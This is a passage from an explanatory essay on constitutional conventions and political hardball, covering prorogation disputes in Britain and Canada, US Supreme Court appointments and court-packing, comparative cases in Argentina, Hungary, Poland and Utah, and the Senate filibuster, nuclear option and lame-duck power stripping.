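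A prorogation is unlawful if it has the effect of "frustrating or preventing, without reasonable justification" Parliament's work as a legislature and as supervisor of the government. A court will intervene only if the effect is serious enough.

Applying this test, the judges found that Parliament had lost five of the eight weeks between its summer recess and the exit date, just before a fundamental constitutional change. Without examining Johnson's motive, they asked whether there was a reason to close Parliament for so long, and they found none in the government's papers. John Major, a former prime minister, gave evidence that preparing a legislative program typically took four to six days. Because the advice was unlawful, everything that followed from it was void, and Parliament had never been prorogued. It met again the next day.

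Hale and Reed accepted that the wish to start a new session is usually reason enough for a prorogation of the customary short length, but a prime minister who departs far from custom has to explain why. The court used political custom to decide when to demand an explanation, though it did not enforce the custom itself.

### Did the Supreme Court make new law?

The legal philosopher John Finnis argues in Policy Exchange's *The unconstitutionality of the Supreme Court's prorogation judgment* (2019) that the judges wrongly moved the conventions about prorogation into the domain of law. He also accuses them of evading the Bill of Rights of 1689, which forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. Martin Loughlin wrote his criticism as a ruling by an imaginary higher court in Policy Exchange's *The Case of Prorogation* (2019). He objects that the judges claimed the authority to say what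 constitutional principles mean and then let their answer override every practical and political consideration. According to LSE's *Professor Martin Loughlin on the inadequacy of the Supreme Court prorogation judgment* (2019), his central complaint is that the court neglected the Crown's place in the constitution.

The court answered the Bill of Rights objection by reasoning that prorogation is hardly one of Parliament's own proceedings, because the Crown imposes it from outside and members cannot debate it or vote on it. Defenders of the ruling can answer the charge of inventing law by pointing out that someone has to set the limits of a power that no text defines, and that courts have long done this for other prerogatives. Ministers who break a convention normally have to face Parliament, but those who misuse prorogation can avoid this while Parliament is suspended.

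Ekins, in *The Supreme Court has done lasting damage to our constitution*, criticizes how the court applied the test more than where the test came from. He considers the supposedly extreme effect on democracy a political judgment, and an exaggerated one, because Parliament still had time to use its power over the government and did so. The law that Parliament passed in early September supports him, and the Commons could also have voted Johnson out that week. The case for having some legal limit therefore seems stronger than the case that this prorogation crossed it, although the government weakened its own case by giving no reason for the five weeks. Finnis is right that no court had stated this limit before, but judges who develop the common law will sometimes make a new rule in the middle of a dispute. When Parliament restored the prerogative power of dissolution in 2022, it barred courts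 from reviewing dissolutions but left the ruling on prorogation in place.

### Canada, 2025 and 2026

Justin Trudeau's prorogation of Parliament in January 2025 tested whether the British limit on prorogation applied in Canada. He announced on January 6 that he would resign once the Liberal Party had chosen a new leader, and that the governor-general had agreed to prorogue Parliament until March 24. All the main opposition leaders had promised to vote against his government at the next opportunity, and their parties together had enough votes to bring it down. President-elect Donald Trump was also threatening a 25 percent tariff on Canadian goods. Two citizens asked a court to declare the prorogation unlawful.

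The challengers lost in the Federal Court's *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2025), but the court also rejected the government's broadest argument. According to Global News, government lawyers had said that courts could not review Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice to prorogue Parliament and that the final judgment belonged to the voters. Chief Justice Paul Crampton held that courts can decide whether a prime minister has exceeded the legal limits of the prorogation power, but he found that the challengers had not proved that Trudeau had done so.

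Crampton declined to adopt the British test. Canada has a written constitution, and its Supreme Court allows unwritten principles only a narrow role beside the text. The facts also differed, because Canada had no deadline like October 31, after which Parliament would have been too late to act. Trudeau's prorogation lasted 77 days, compared with a recent average of about 40, and affected five scheduled sitting weeks, as many as the British Parliament lost.

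The finding on the confidence vote is more useful for judging conventions. The rule that a government must keep the confidence of the House is a convention, so the Federal Court could not enforce it. The court also would not count the party leaders' public promises as evidence of what the House would do. It looked at actual votes, and the House had rejected a no-confidence motion by 180 to 152 on December 9. The New Democrats' leader made his promise eleven days later, during the winter recess. An earlier Canadian ruling had said that the prime minister, who has the most to lose from the decision, should determine when a government has lost confidence.

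Outside a courtroom, the promises are strong evidence. *(Pro)Rogue-ish* (2025), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, welcomes the dismissal of the case but accepts that the prorogation very probably prevented a vote of no confidence. Both positions are reasonable. The citizens had to prove when a vote would have taken place, and their best evidence was a committee chairman's plan to get one by January 30. A historian or a legislator doesn't have to prove the date and may conclude that Trudeau postponed a probable defeat.

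His motives were no easier to determine. Some of his stated reasons concerned Parliament, such as months of deadlock over a demand for documents, and others concerned his party's need for a new leader. Crampton called the overall circumstances "troubling" but said he could not disentangle the reasons. He left open whether a prime minister may lawfully prorogue Parliament to avoid a particular confidence vote, the same question that arose in 2008.

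That question is now before the Federal Court of Appeal. Mactavish (2026), in *MacKinnon v. Canada (Attorney General)*, ruled for the court on April 22 that the dispute had become moot but that the court would hear it anyway, because prorogations end too quickly for appeals to be heard in time. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, had dissolved Parliament twelve days before the challengers filed their appeal. The appeal is still awaiting a hearing, according to *Canadians challenged the prorogation of Parliament*, a page by the Justice Centre, which funds the challengers' lawyers.

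### Voters, governors-general and courts

Elections have been a poor test of conventions, however democratic the Canadian government's appeal to the voters sounds. In each case, the party that had gained from the disputed act won the next election. Fraser won in 1975, Harper and Johnson won majorities in 2011 and December 2019, and Carney's Liberals stayed in power in April 2025. These results don't show that voters approved of the acts, because voters were also choosing a government and had the economy, Brexit or Trump to consider. An election can't settle a question such as whether the Senate may block supply. Still, a politician planning hardball might reasonably conclude from this record that voters are unlikely to punish it.

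A governor-general can act within hours, before the damage is done, and can weigh political facts that a court would exclude. But the office has almost no moderate options. Kerr ended the deadlock in an afternoon by using its most extreme power, and Australians have argued for fifty years about whether he was entitled to use it. In Canada, there is no known case of a governor-general refusing a prime minister's advice to prorogue, so a prime minister has little reason to fear a refusal. A governor-general may also owe the job to the prime minister, as Kerr did, and need not explain the decision.

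Courts have to hear both sides and give reasons that the next government can read. The British judges could decide whether Parliament was prorogued, and it was sitting within a day, but they had no power to decide whether Johnson should remain prime minister, and he stayed in office. A court also needs a legal limit to apply, which is why the challenges to the two prorogations had different outcomes even though Parliament lost five weeks in each. In Canada, Trudeau won because the challengers failed to prove a legal breach, but the court never ruled on whether convention required him to give the House a vote.

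## Appointing judges, changing the size of courts and ending judges' terms

A government that loses in court, as Boris Johnson's did in 2019, can obey the ruling or try to change the judges. Most constitutions allow some ways of changing them. Politicians can block or hurry appointments, add or remove seats, or end judges' terms early by lowering the retirement age.

These practices are usually called court-packing, though scholars disagree about how much the term covers. Braver (2020), in *Court-Packing*, limits it to changing the number of seats primarily to shift a court's ideological balance. Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, include any deliberate and irregular change to a court's membership that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. By "irregular" they mean that the change departs from constitutional norms, including conventions. They consider a change's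 effect and not what politicians intended, which makes their definition easier to apply because motives are hard to prove. But whether a change counts as court-packing then often depends on whether a convention existed.

### Blocking and rushing appointments

Justice Antonin Scalia died in 2016 and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 2020, both presidential election years. In 2016 the Republican majority in the US Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, President Barack Obama's nominee to replace Scalia. In 2020 a Republican majority confirmed Amy Coney Barrett, President Donald Trump's nominee to replace Ginsburg.

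| | Garland, 2016 | Barrett, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat fell vacant | February 13, 269 days before the election | September 18, 46 days before the election |
| President announced nominee | March 16 | September 26 |
| Senate's response | No hearing; the nomination expired on January 3, 2017, after 293 days | Confirmation on October 26, after 30 days and 8 days before the election |
| Vote | None | 52–48, with no Democrat in favor and one Republican against |
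| Republicans' stated rule | The next president should fill the seat, so that voters have a say | A Senate controlled by the president's own party may fill the seat |
| Democrats' stated rule | The Senate should consider a sitting president's nominee | The rule of 2016 should bind both parties |

The Republican rule of 2016 had little support in earlier practice. The Senate confirmed Louis Brandeis in June 1916 and Anthony Kennedy in February 1988, both election years. A Democratic Senate approved Kennedy, a Republican president's nominee, by 97 to 0, although his seat had fallen vacant the previous summer. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, replied that no Senate since 1888 had confirmed an opposing president's nominee to a seat that fell vacant in an election year. That was true, but such a vacancy seems to have occurred only once between 1888 and 2016, in 1956, when the Senate was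 in recess and President Eisenhower made a temporary appointment.

There is also little evidence that anyone had felt bound by such a rule. Republicans quoted a June 1992 speech in which Joe Biden, then the Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, suggested putting off hearings until after the campaign if a justice resigned that summer. No justice did, and Biden's proposal would have restrained a Republican president without disadvantaging his own party.

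Kosař and Šipulová discuss another possible convention, that the Senate may not confirm a justice in an election year without support from both parties. If it existed, Barrett's confirmation broke it and the refusal to confirm Garland did not. The earlier confirmations fit this rule, but they are weak evidence for it, because for most of the twentieth century nominees got votes from both parties whether or not it was an election year. Kosař and Šipulová leave the question open, although their table of court-packing techniques lists the United States in 2016 as a case of "thwarting the selection".

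The better candidate for a convention is the rule that the Senate considers whomever the president nominates. Nominees had routinely testified since the mid-1950s, and the Senate voted even on nominees most senators opposed, such as Robert Bork, whom it rejected in 1987. The rule also has a good purpose, because a vote makes senators answer for their choice. Republicans probably broke this convention in 2016 by refusing to consider Garland. They held 54 Senate seats, so they could have followed it and still kept him off the Court by giving him a hearing and then voting him down.

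Barrett's confirmation was unusually fast, but before 2016 few people would have objected to a president and a Senate of the same party filling a seat. *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (Stanton, 2026) recounts the objection that Republicans were ignoring their own precedent. Senator Lindsey Graham had told people in 2016 to "use my words against me" if a Republican president had a vacancy in the last year of his first term. In 2020 he chaired the committee that approved Barrett. McConnell's position was more consistent, because he had mentioned the point about divided government in 2016. But a rule that lets a Senate majority block its opponents' nominees and confirm those of its own party restrains nobody, since the majority would do that anyway.

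Democrats may soon face the same choice. *Democrats Plan Supreme Court Overhaul, Starting With Filibuster Elimination* (Chastain, 2026) reports that they won the Senate in November 2026 and will hold it by 56 to 44 from January. No Supreme Court seat is vacant. *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (Political Wire, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Justice Samuel Alito, 76, has told people close to him that he does not intend to retire immediately. Republicans may therefore lose their chance to replace him while they still control the Senate.

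Before the election, Senate Democrats warned that a Trump nominee could be blocked, as Garland was, according to Raw Story's *Democrats vow revenge for Supreme Court shenanigans if they gain majority* (2026). In Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026), Phil Brest, who heads the progressive American Constitution Society, suggested that Democrats could follow "the McConnell precedent" and keep a seat open for two years. That would go well beyond McConnell's 2016 argument, which covered only election years. His former chief counsel, Michael Fragoso, thinks keeping a seat open for a year and a half would be much harder. The political scientist Casey Burgat warns that presidents might be able to fill seats only when their party controls the Senate.

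### Changing the number of seats

The US Constitution does not fix the size of the Supreme Court. The first Congress chose six justices in 1789, and Congress changed the number seven times in the nineteenth century (Keck 2020, *The History and Legitimacy of Court Expansion*). People who now want to add seats cite these changes as precedents.

Braver examined all seven changes in the Supreme Court's size and thinks they are poor precedents. Congress raised the number of justices to seven in 1807, nine in 1837 and ten in 1863, when justices also had to travel to sit in regional circuit courts and new states required more circuits and justices to serve them. The party in power gained an appointment or two, but the need for circuits limited how many seats it could add, and the additions did not swing the court's majority.

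The other four changes were attempts at packing, by Braver's definition. In 1801 the outgoing Federalists cut the court from six seats to five, effective at the next vacancy, to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment. Jefferson's party repealed the law the next year, before it had removed a seat. In 1866 Republicans in Congress abolished seats so that President Andrew Johnson could not fill them. They set the number at nine in 1869, once their own candidate had won the presidency. Braver accepts that this worked, but neither major party supported Johnson, so nobody was likely to retaliate for him.

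Keck draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He sees proposals to change the court's size and powers as a recurring part of American politics, and he thinks Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan would probably have passed in other circumstances. Braver seems right that the old expansions are weak precedents for a partisan one today, because the reason for them no longer exists. But they show that people did not treat nine as a fixed number of justices before Roosevelt. The law professor Tara Grove, whose work Braver discusses, dates the norm against court packing only to the 1950s.

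Roosevelt had just won 46 of the 48 states, and the Supreme Court had struck down important parts of his New Deal program. He asked Congress to let him appoint one new justice for every justice over seventy who had served at least ten years and declined to retire. Six justices were over seventy, so he would have gained six appointments at once. He claimed the court was falling behind with its work, but the court quickly refuted this.

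Roosevelt's own party then turned against him. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in which Democrats had a large majority, called the bill a "violation of the organic law" (quoted in Balkinization, 2017). Many opponents shared Roosevelt's policy aims. According to Law & Liberty, they proposed constitutional amendments instead, to widen federal powers or to require a supermajority of justices to strike down a statute, but Roosevelt considered amendments too slow. Meanwhile, the court upheld a minimum wage law and the Social Security Act, and one of its conservatives retired, which made the plan look unnecessary. In July the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. Even so, by the end of 1941 seven of the nine justices were Roosevelt's nominees, according to Kosař and Šipulová.

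The defeat of Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court is better evidence of a convention against court-packing than the decades without another attempt that followed, because Roosevelt had a motive and a huge majority in Congress. Democratic senators blocked their own president's plan and gave a constitutional reason for doing so.

In 1990, President Carlos Menem of Argentina raised the number of supreme court judges from five to nine, which gave him four seats to fill immediately. The new majority ruled for him so reliably that Argentines called it the "automatic majority". In 1994, he backed constitutional changes that seemed to reduce his powers and strengthen judicial independence. But when safeguards are adopted after a leader has packed a court, they protect the judges that leader chose.

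Argentine governments had changed or tried to change the court's size several times before Menem, and in 2006 Congress voted to return it to five judges. Kosař and Šipulová argue that packing is irregular however often it happens. This is doubtful under the Jennings test, because a rule that every government breaks may no longer bind anyone, even if the reason for having the rule remains.

The recent U.S. examples of enlarging a court are state supreme courts. Arizona and Georgia each added two justices in 2016. Utah went from five to seven in January 2026, after the House voted 57 to 18 for the change (Deseret News, 2026). The bill passed in nine working days, according to KUER's *2 more justices* (2026). Under the Utah Legislature's *Court Amendments* (2026), the change would normally have taken effect on May 6, but because two-thirds of each house approved it, it took effect as soon as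 Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill.

The bill's sponsor said that Utah already had five justices in 1917 and had since grown from 500,000 people to 3.5 million, and that neighboring states of similar size had seven or nine justices. But Chief Justice Matthew Durrant told legislators that his court had "essentially no backlog" and asked for more judges in the lower courts, and the bill did add some. Experience elsewhere gives little support to the argument that a larger court is more efficient. Several Arizona justices thought that their court worked more slowly at first after it expanded, because more people had to review each opinion. Arizona's court now issues slightly more rulings a year than it did before expanding, and Georgia's issues slightly fewer.

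The Utah legislature had recently lost cases on abortion, school vouchers and redistricting. Associated Press (2026) reported that it was preparing an appeal in the redistricting case, and the new justices could have been in place to hear it. Cox filled the two new seats in June. Two more seats then needed filling because Durrant was retiring and Justice Diana Hagen had resigned after the Utah House released an already dismissed misconduct complaint against her. The Daily Herald's *Cox appoints 2 more justices in year of major changes* (2026) reports that Cox will have appointed six of the seven justices. Gehrke's *The Republican overhaul of Utah’s Supreme Court is complete* (2026) reports that the state senate confirmed the last two almost unanimously in September. Only two of the six owe their seats to the expansion, but that was the part of the turnover that the legislature chose.

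### Ending judges' terms early

Lowering the retirement age removes judges who have done nothing wrong, and it looks neutral because it applies to everyone. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government cut the age for judges from 70 to 62 starting in 2012, and roughly one judge in ten had to leave within a year. The government said it wanted a uniform retirement age for public employees and more room for younger lawyers.

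In November 2012, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Hungary* that lowering the retirement age for judges was unlawful age discrimination. It accepted the government's aims as legitimate but found the change too abrupt. Hungary was also planning to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65, but was giving everyone else years to adjust. Hungary's own Constitutional Court had already struck down the rule in July, after the first judges had left. Judges could later return or take compensation, but court presidents got their old posts back only if nobody else had filled them. The EU court's ruling also didn't address the main worry, that the government now had many judicial posts to fill.

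Poland's conflict over its courts began on October 8, 2015, less than three weeks before an election, when a parliamentary majority led by the centrist party Civic Platform elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal. Three were to replace judges whose terms ended on November 6, while that parliament was still in office. The other two seats would not become vacant until December.

In October 2015, Poland's parliament, led by Civic Platform, elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, three for seats falling vacant in November and two for seats falling vacant in December. The nationalist party Law and Justice then won the parliamentary election, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from that party, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament declared their elections void and on December 2 chose five judges of its own, four of whom Duda swore in that night. The next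 day the Tribunal ruled that the October elections were valid for the three November seats but not for the two December ones. Both parties had therefore broken the rules, Civic Platform by filling two seats too many and Law and Justice by filling three. The Tribunal could correct Civic Platform's breach, but Law and Justice ignored the ruling and kept the three seats.

Under the Tribunal's reasoning, the parliament in office when a seat falls vacant has the right to fill it. Under the same rule in the United States, the Senate of 2016 would have decided on Garland and the Senate of 2020 on Barrett, though neither nominee would have been guaranteed a majority.

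In 2018 Law and Justice lowered the retirement age on Poland's Supreme Court from 70 to 65. This threatened 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Judges could ask Duda to let them stay, but he could refuse without giving reasons, and no court could review his decision. Poland reinstated the judges after an interim order from the EU court. In June 2019 the EU court held in *Commission v Poland* that the law violated judicial independence, which bars governments from removing judges without a compelling reason. It doubted that the law was really meant to match the general retirement age, as the government claimed, partly because Duda could exempt whomever he liked. That November it also ruled against similar changes in the ordinary courts, where the retirement age had become 60 for women and 65 for men.

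Poland's 2018 law violated the EU treaties, although someone who checked it only against Polish statutes might have found nothing wrong with it. In a country not bound by such treaties, unwritten norms might have been the only constraint on a similar law.

### Telling reform from capture

Courts sometimes need more judges or different terms. Four signs help distinguish a reform from an attempt to capture a court, and observers can check all four at the time.

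Timing is the easiest sign to see but the least reliable. Utah's bill came after a run of court defeats and before an important appeal, and Civic Platform acted just before an election. But governments often notice a court's faults when they lose cases there, so suspicious timing is only a reason to look closer.

It is more useful to ask who will fill the seats in the next year or so, and how many, because this can be worked out without guessing at motives. The number was six for Roosevelt, four for Menem and two for Cox.

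The best sign that politicians are enlarging a court in good faith is a delay before the change takes full effect. The EU's General Court grew from 28 judges to 54, and the Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from 13 in 2003 to 33 in 2020. Kosař and Šipulová don't count either as court-packing, because the new posts were added over several years and the politicians responsible could not expect to control the result. In Utah, the president of the state senate argued that if judges don't make political decisions, it shouldn't matter which judges the state has. If he was right, the legislature could have let the winner of the 2028 election for governor fill the new seats. An urgent backlog would have been a reason not to wait, but the chief justice had said there was none.

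Consent from the other party also matters a great deal, but a large majority doesn't always include it. Utah's two-thirds majority was entirely Republican, with Democrats united against the bill, and Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the Hungarian parliament by itself. The opposition may refuse consent for selfish reasons, so a lack of consent is weaker evidence than its presence. Kosař and Šipulová would require any plan to rebalance an unrepresentative court to have either support from several parties or review by several bodies.

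Tushnet rejects this approach. In *Court-Packing*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, he argues that nobody can judge a change to a court apart from the political program it serves. He has a point, because a court that blocks land reform is a different obstacle from one that protects a free press. But people who disagree about the program would then also disagree about every change to the court, and they most need a common test.

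The signs give different results for the American plans now under discussion. *Centrist Dems’ Supreme Court plan boosts momentum for revamp* (Razor, 2026) reports that the center-left group Third Way wants 18-year terms for justices, which would give every president two appointments per presidential term. The group opposes new seats because the parties could keep adding them in turn. A constitutional amendment proposed by Representative Johnny Olszewski would also set an 18-year limit but apply it to sitting justices. *Three Supreme Court Justices could be forced out at once under plan* (Yemi) notes that Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Alito, all conservatives, would have to leave. Olszewski's plan therefore fails the test on immediate gain, which Third Way's could pass if it spared sitting justices.

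Other Democrats want thirteen justices, while House Republicans proposed a constitutional amendment to cap the number at nine (News From The States, *9 justices on the Supreme Court or 13?*, 2026). The cap would have bound both parties, but it would also have protected the current conservative majority from court expansion. The amendment failed in September (de Guzman, *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul*, 2026). Amendments need two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so neither party can pass one alone. From January, Democrats will be able to keep a seat empty on their own, but a statute adding seats would need 60 votes in the Senate, unless they changed the rules, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

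## Legislative procedure as a weapon

Democrats would need 60 votes to enlarge the Supreme Court because of the Senate's own rules, not the Constitution. Those rules let a minority block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. A vote to end debate is called a cloture vote. Legislatures mostly write their own rules of procedure, and courts seldom interfere, so a majority can use the rules to weaken its opponents with less trouble and publicity than most other kinds of hardball involve.

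### The filibuster

The filibuster became possible after 1806, when the Senate dropped its procedure for ending debate by a simple majority, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. In 1917 the Senate allowed two-thirds of those voting to end a debate, and in 1975 it lowered the requirement to three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Filibustering had already become much easier in 1972 with the "two-track" system, which let the Senate conduct other business while a filibuster continued, according to Ballotpedia's *Filibuster and reconciliation in the United States Congress*. Senators no longer have to keep talking, and 41 of them can stop a bill by withholding their votes for cloture.

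The threat of a filibuster is often enough to stop or change a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017), a leader who expects a filibuster may never bring the bill up, and its sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid one. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure for some tax and spending bills that needs only a simple majority.

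Confirming a nominee in the Senate has always taken a simple majority, but a minority could block the vote by filibuster. For a long time it rarely tried, and no senator filed a cloture motion on a nomination until 1968. The majority did not take that power away. Both sides practiced forbearance, and each had less reason to continue once the other stopped.

### How the nuclear option works

Changing the text of the cloture rule, Rule XXII, is very hard, because ending debate on such a change takes two-thirds of those voting. The nuclear option leaves the text alone and changes how the Senate applies it. The Senate is the final judge of its own rules and can overrule its presiding officer by a simple majority. Opponents could normally filibuster the appeal against the ruling, but in 2013 Democrats found a way around this, which the Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Nominations*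 sets out:

1. A cloture vote on a nominee fails for lack of 60 votes. The majority leader votes no, because a senator on the losing side cannot ask for another vote.
2. The leader asks the Senate to reconsider, and a simple majority agrees. The rules allow no debate on a cloture motion, so they also allow none on an appeal connected with it.
3. The leader makes a point of order, which is a claim about what the rules require. Here the claim is that a simple majority is enough for cloture.
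4. The presiding officer rejects the claim, because the rule requires three-fifths.
5. The leader appeals, and a simple majority overturns the ruling. This sets a precedent for later presiding officers.
6. The Senate repeats the cloture vote, which now succeeds.

Mitch McConnell, then the minority leader, tested the new precedent minutes after the Senate set it in 2013 by making a point of order that Rule XXII required a three-fifths vote. The presiding officer ruled against him because of the precedent, although the text of the rule still requires three-fifths.

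LegBranch's *Republicans go nuclear* concludes that the precedent the Senate set with the nuclear option in 2019 violated Rule XXII. That reading of the rule seems right. But the Constitution lets each house determine its own rules, and a court is very unlikely to overrule the Senate's reading of them. The nuclear option is therefore lawful for practical purposes, even when it contradicts the rule it supposedly interprets.

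### Four uses and one postponement

The first serious threat to use the nuclear option came in 2005. Democrats had been filibustering several of George W. Bush's nominees to the appeals courts, and the Republican leader, Bill Frist, proposed to end the filibusters by a simple majority vote. Seven senators from each party then signed an agreement. The seven Democrats would filibuster judicial nominees only in "extraordinary circumstances" and would allow votes on three of the nominees. In return, the seven Republicans would oppose any change to the rules during that Congress.

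The bargain worked because Frist had only 48 votes without the seven Republicans, too few to overturn a ruling, and the Democrats had only 38 without their seven, too few to sustain a filibuster. The agreement postponed the first use of the nuclear option by eight years, but it let each senator decide what counted as extraordinary circumstances, and the Republicans' promise expired with that Congress.

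| Date | Majority | Change | Votes to overturn the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2013 | Democratic | Simple majority can end debate on all nominees except those to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| April 6, 2017 | Republican | The same for Supreme Court nominees | 52–48 |
| April 3, 2019 | Republican | Debate after cloture cut from 30 hours to 2 for most executive nominees and for district judges | 51–48 on each group |
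| September 11 and 17, 2025 | Republican | Simple majority can confirm most executive nominees in groups | 53–45 and 52–47 |

In 2013 Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, complained that Republicans were blocking three nominees to an important appeals court in Washington, and said that half of all filibusters of nominees in American history had taken place under Barack Obama. Such filibusters had increased, but his figure was based on cloture motions, which leaders sometimes file when nobody is filibustering.

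In 2017, McConnell complained that Democrats were filibustering Neil Gorsuch, Donald Trump's first Supreme Court nominee. He called this "unprecedented" and said the Senate had to "restore the norms and traditions" it had lost (Roll Call, 2017). But senators had filibustered Abe Fortas's nomination as chief justice in 1968, although members of both parties took part. McConnell's own record also weakened his appeal to the old norms, since he had refused Merrick Garland a hearing for the same seat a year earlier.

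By 2019 he was complaining about delay, objecting that the Senate had to hold 128 cloture votes on nominations in Trump's first two years (Congressional Record, 2019). The earlier use of the nuclear option was part of the cause, because a minority that can no longer defeat nominees can still make each one take as much Senate time as possible. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that cloture votes on nominations became more common after 2013.

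Republicans made a similar complaint in 2025, with better evidence. The average time to confirm a nominee had risen from 49 days to 193 over six administrations, according to OPB's *Senate Republicans turn to ‘nuclear option’ to speed confirmation of Trump nominees* (2025). The Senate Republican Leader's *Republicans Will Restore the Senate’s Nominations Process* (2025) traced the problem to the Democrats' filibuster of Miguel Estrada, a Bush nominee. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, blamed the delays on the quality of Trump's nominees and called the change an "act of genuflection to the executive branch". But FOX 5 DC's *Senate confirms 48 Trump nominees in single vote* notes that Democrats had considered confirming nominees in groups when Joe Biden was president.

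The new procedure excludes federal judges and 21 senior posts, including most of the cabinet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025). Republicans used it to confirm 48 people together on September 18 and, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, another 107 on October 7. The procedure is faster, but a senator can no longer vote against one nominee in a group without voting against all the others.

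### The filibuster in December 2026

The 60-vote requirement has survived for ordinary legislation. In January 2022, Schumer tried to weaken it to pass a voting rights bill, but two Democrats joined the Republicans and he lost 48 to 52. During the 2025 government shutdown, Trump pressed Republicans to abolish it, but they refused.

The pressure returned in the summer of 2026 over the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to prove their citizenship. *John Thune Isn't Bowing to Trump's Pressure* (Elliott, 2026) quotes Trump saying of Thune, the Senate Republican leader, "He's got the votes." With 53 Republicans in the Senate, Thune could have the votes only if the party found a way around the filibuster. Republicans held an overnight session in August but did not pass the bill, according to *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (Scripps News, 2026).

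This refusal is good evidence of a norm by the Jennings test, because the majority had the power and a strong motive to use it. But self-interest may also explain it. PolitiFact noted during the 2025 shutdown that the filibuster gives every senator personal leverage, which many would not want to lose. Republicans will also need the filibuster in January, when Democrats take over with 56 seats.

Some Democrats say the filibuster blocks bills that would help Americans, while others value the debate it encourages and the power it gives a minority (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). On December 1, Schumer kept his post as leader against Chris Van Hollen, who wants to abolish the filibuster. Schumer has not committed to a position since the election. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) describes five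 reforms under discussion but notes that Trump's veto could make them pointless until 2029. If Democrats leave the filibuster alone until then, their restraint will be weak evidence of respect for the norm, since they would be giving up almost nothing.

### Taking powers from the winner

A lame-duck session takes place after an election and before the winners take office. Legislatures often have urgent work to finish then, but in North Carolina and Wisconsin the outgoing party used these sessions to weaken offices it had just lost.

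In 2016 Roy Cooper, a Democrat, narrowly beat North Carolina's Republican governor, Pat McCrory. That December the Republican legislature held a surprise special session, and McCrory signed laws that reduced his successor's powers. Until then, the governor had appointed the state elections board, and his party had held a majority on it. The legislature replaced it with a board divided equally between the parties. It also took away the governor's power to appoint university trustees and made his cabinet choices subject to the state senate's approval. The number of employees he could hire and fire at will, which the legislature had earlier raised for McCrory, was cut from 1,500 to 425.

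Cooper sued and won about half of what he wanted. A lower court rejected the limit on at-will employees, and then in January 2018 the state supreme court struck down a revised version of the elections board because it left the governor too little control over carrying out the election laws. But the senate kept its power over the cabinet, and he did not get the university appointments back.

Republicans tried again in 2024, when another Democrat, Josh Stein, won the governorship and they were about to lose their veto-proof majority. They passed a bill with disaster relief in its title that gave the power to appoint the elections board to the state auditor, an office a Republican had just won. The bill also barred the incoming attorney general, a Democrat, from arguing in court that a state law was invalid. Cooper vetoed it, and the legislature overrode him. In April 2025 a trial court ruled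 the transfer of the elections board unconstitutional, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within days. The auditor then appointed a board with a Republican majority. The state supreme court, which had gone from a Democratic to a Republican majority since 2018, declined to step in while the appeal continued.

In 2018, Wisconsin Democrats won the offices of governor and attorney general, but Republicans kept the legislature. That December, Republicans introduced and passed a package of laws within a few days, in a session that ran overnight. The laws required the attorney general to get a legislative committee's approval before settling many lawsuits, and reduced the new governor's control over the state's economic development agency and over guidance published by state agencies. The state supreme court upheld the session in 2019 and most of the laws in 2020, though it struck down the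 provisions on guidance. In June 2025 it ruled unanimously that the legislature could not require its approval for two important kinds of settlement. By then the attorney general had worked under the requirement for more than six years, so legislators can get much of what they want from a law even if a court eventually strikes it down.

Some of these changes, such as an evenly divided elections board, were defensible on their merits, and North Carolina's Republicans could point out that Democrats had stripped a Republican lieutenant governor of powers after the 1988 election. But Republican legislators in both states had left the same powers with McCrory and Wisconsin's Scott Walker, and objected to them only when those governors lost. If they had wanted the reforms for their own sake, they could have delayed them until after the next election for governor, since nobody yet knew who would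 win it.

*Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design* (Rogers) describes how Bolivia's governing party changed the legislature's rules after the 2020 election. The party had won 55 percent of the seats but lost its two-thirds majority. In the last hours of the old term, it used its outgoing two-thirds majority to let a simple majority close debates, exempt bills from normal procedure and change the rules again. The election had given the opposition a veto over these decisions, and the outgoing legislature removed it before the new members could use it.

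The US Congress is now in a lame-duck session. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Republicans keep control until January 3, 2027. Thune promised to extend "the number of days we're here" and hold more votes, according to Political Wire's *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push* (2026). On November 9, Walker (2026) reported in *Congress faces an especially lame lame-duck session* that Senate Republicans were racing to confirm more officials and judges. They also had to pass a defense bill and avoid another lapse in funding, and Democrats had little reason to help them with anything else.

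Confirming nominees in the weeks before the new Senate takes office is much milder than what happened in North Carolina. The Senate is filling offices that already exist, for a president who remains in power, and both parties have done the same before. Judges serve for life, so the effects will last, but the new Senate will have every power the old one had.

### Shutdowns and the debt limit

Congress can also threaten to withhold something the country needs. If it doesn't pass funding bills, parts of the government shut down. This happened for 43 days in 2025, when Senate Democrats used the filibuster to demand an extension of health insurance subsidies. If Congress doesn't raise the debt limit, the Treasury eventually can't borrow to pay for spending Congress has already approved. House Republicans used this threat in 2011 to get spending cuts from Obama, and a major rating agency downgraded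 American debt soon afterwards.

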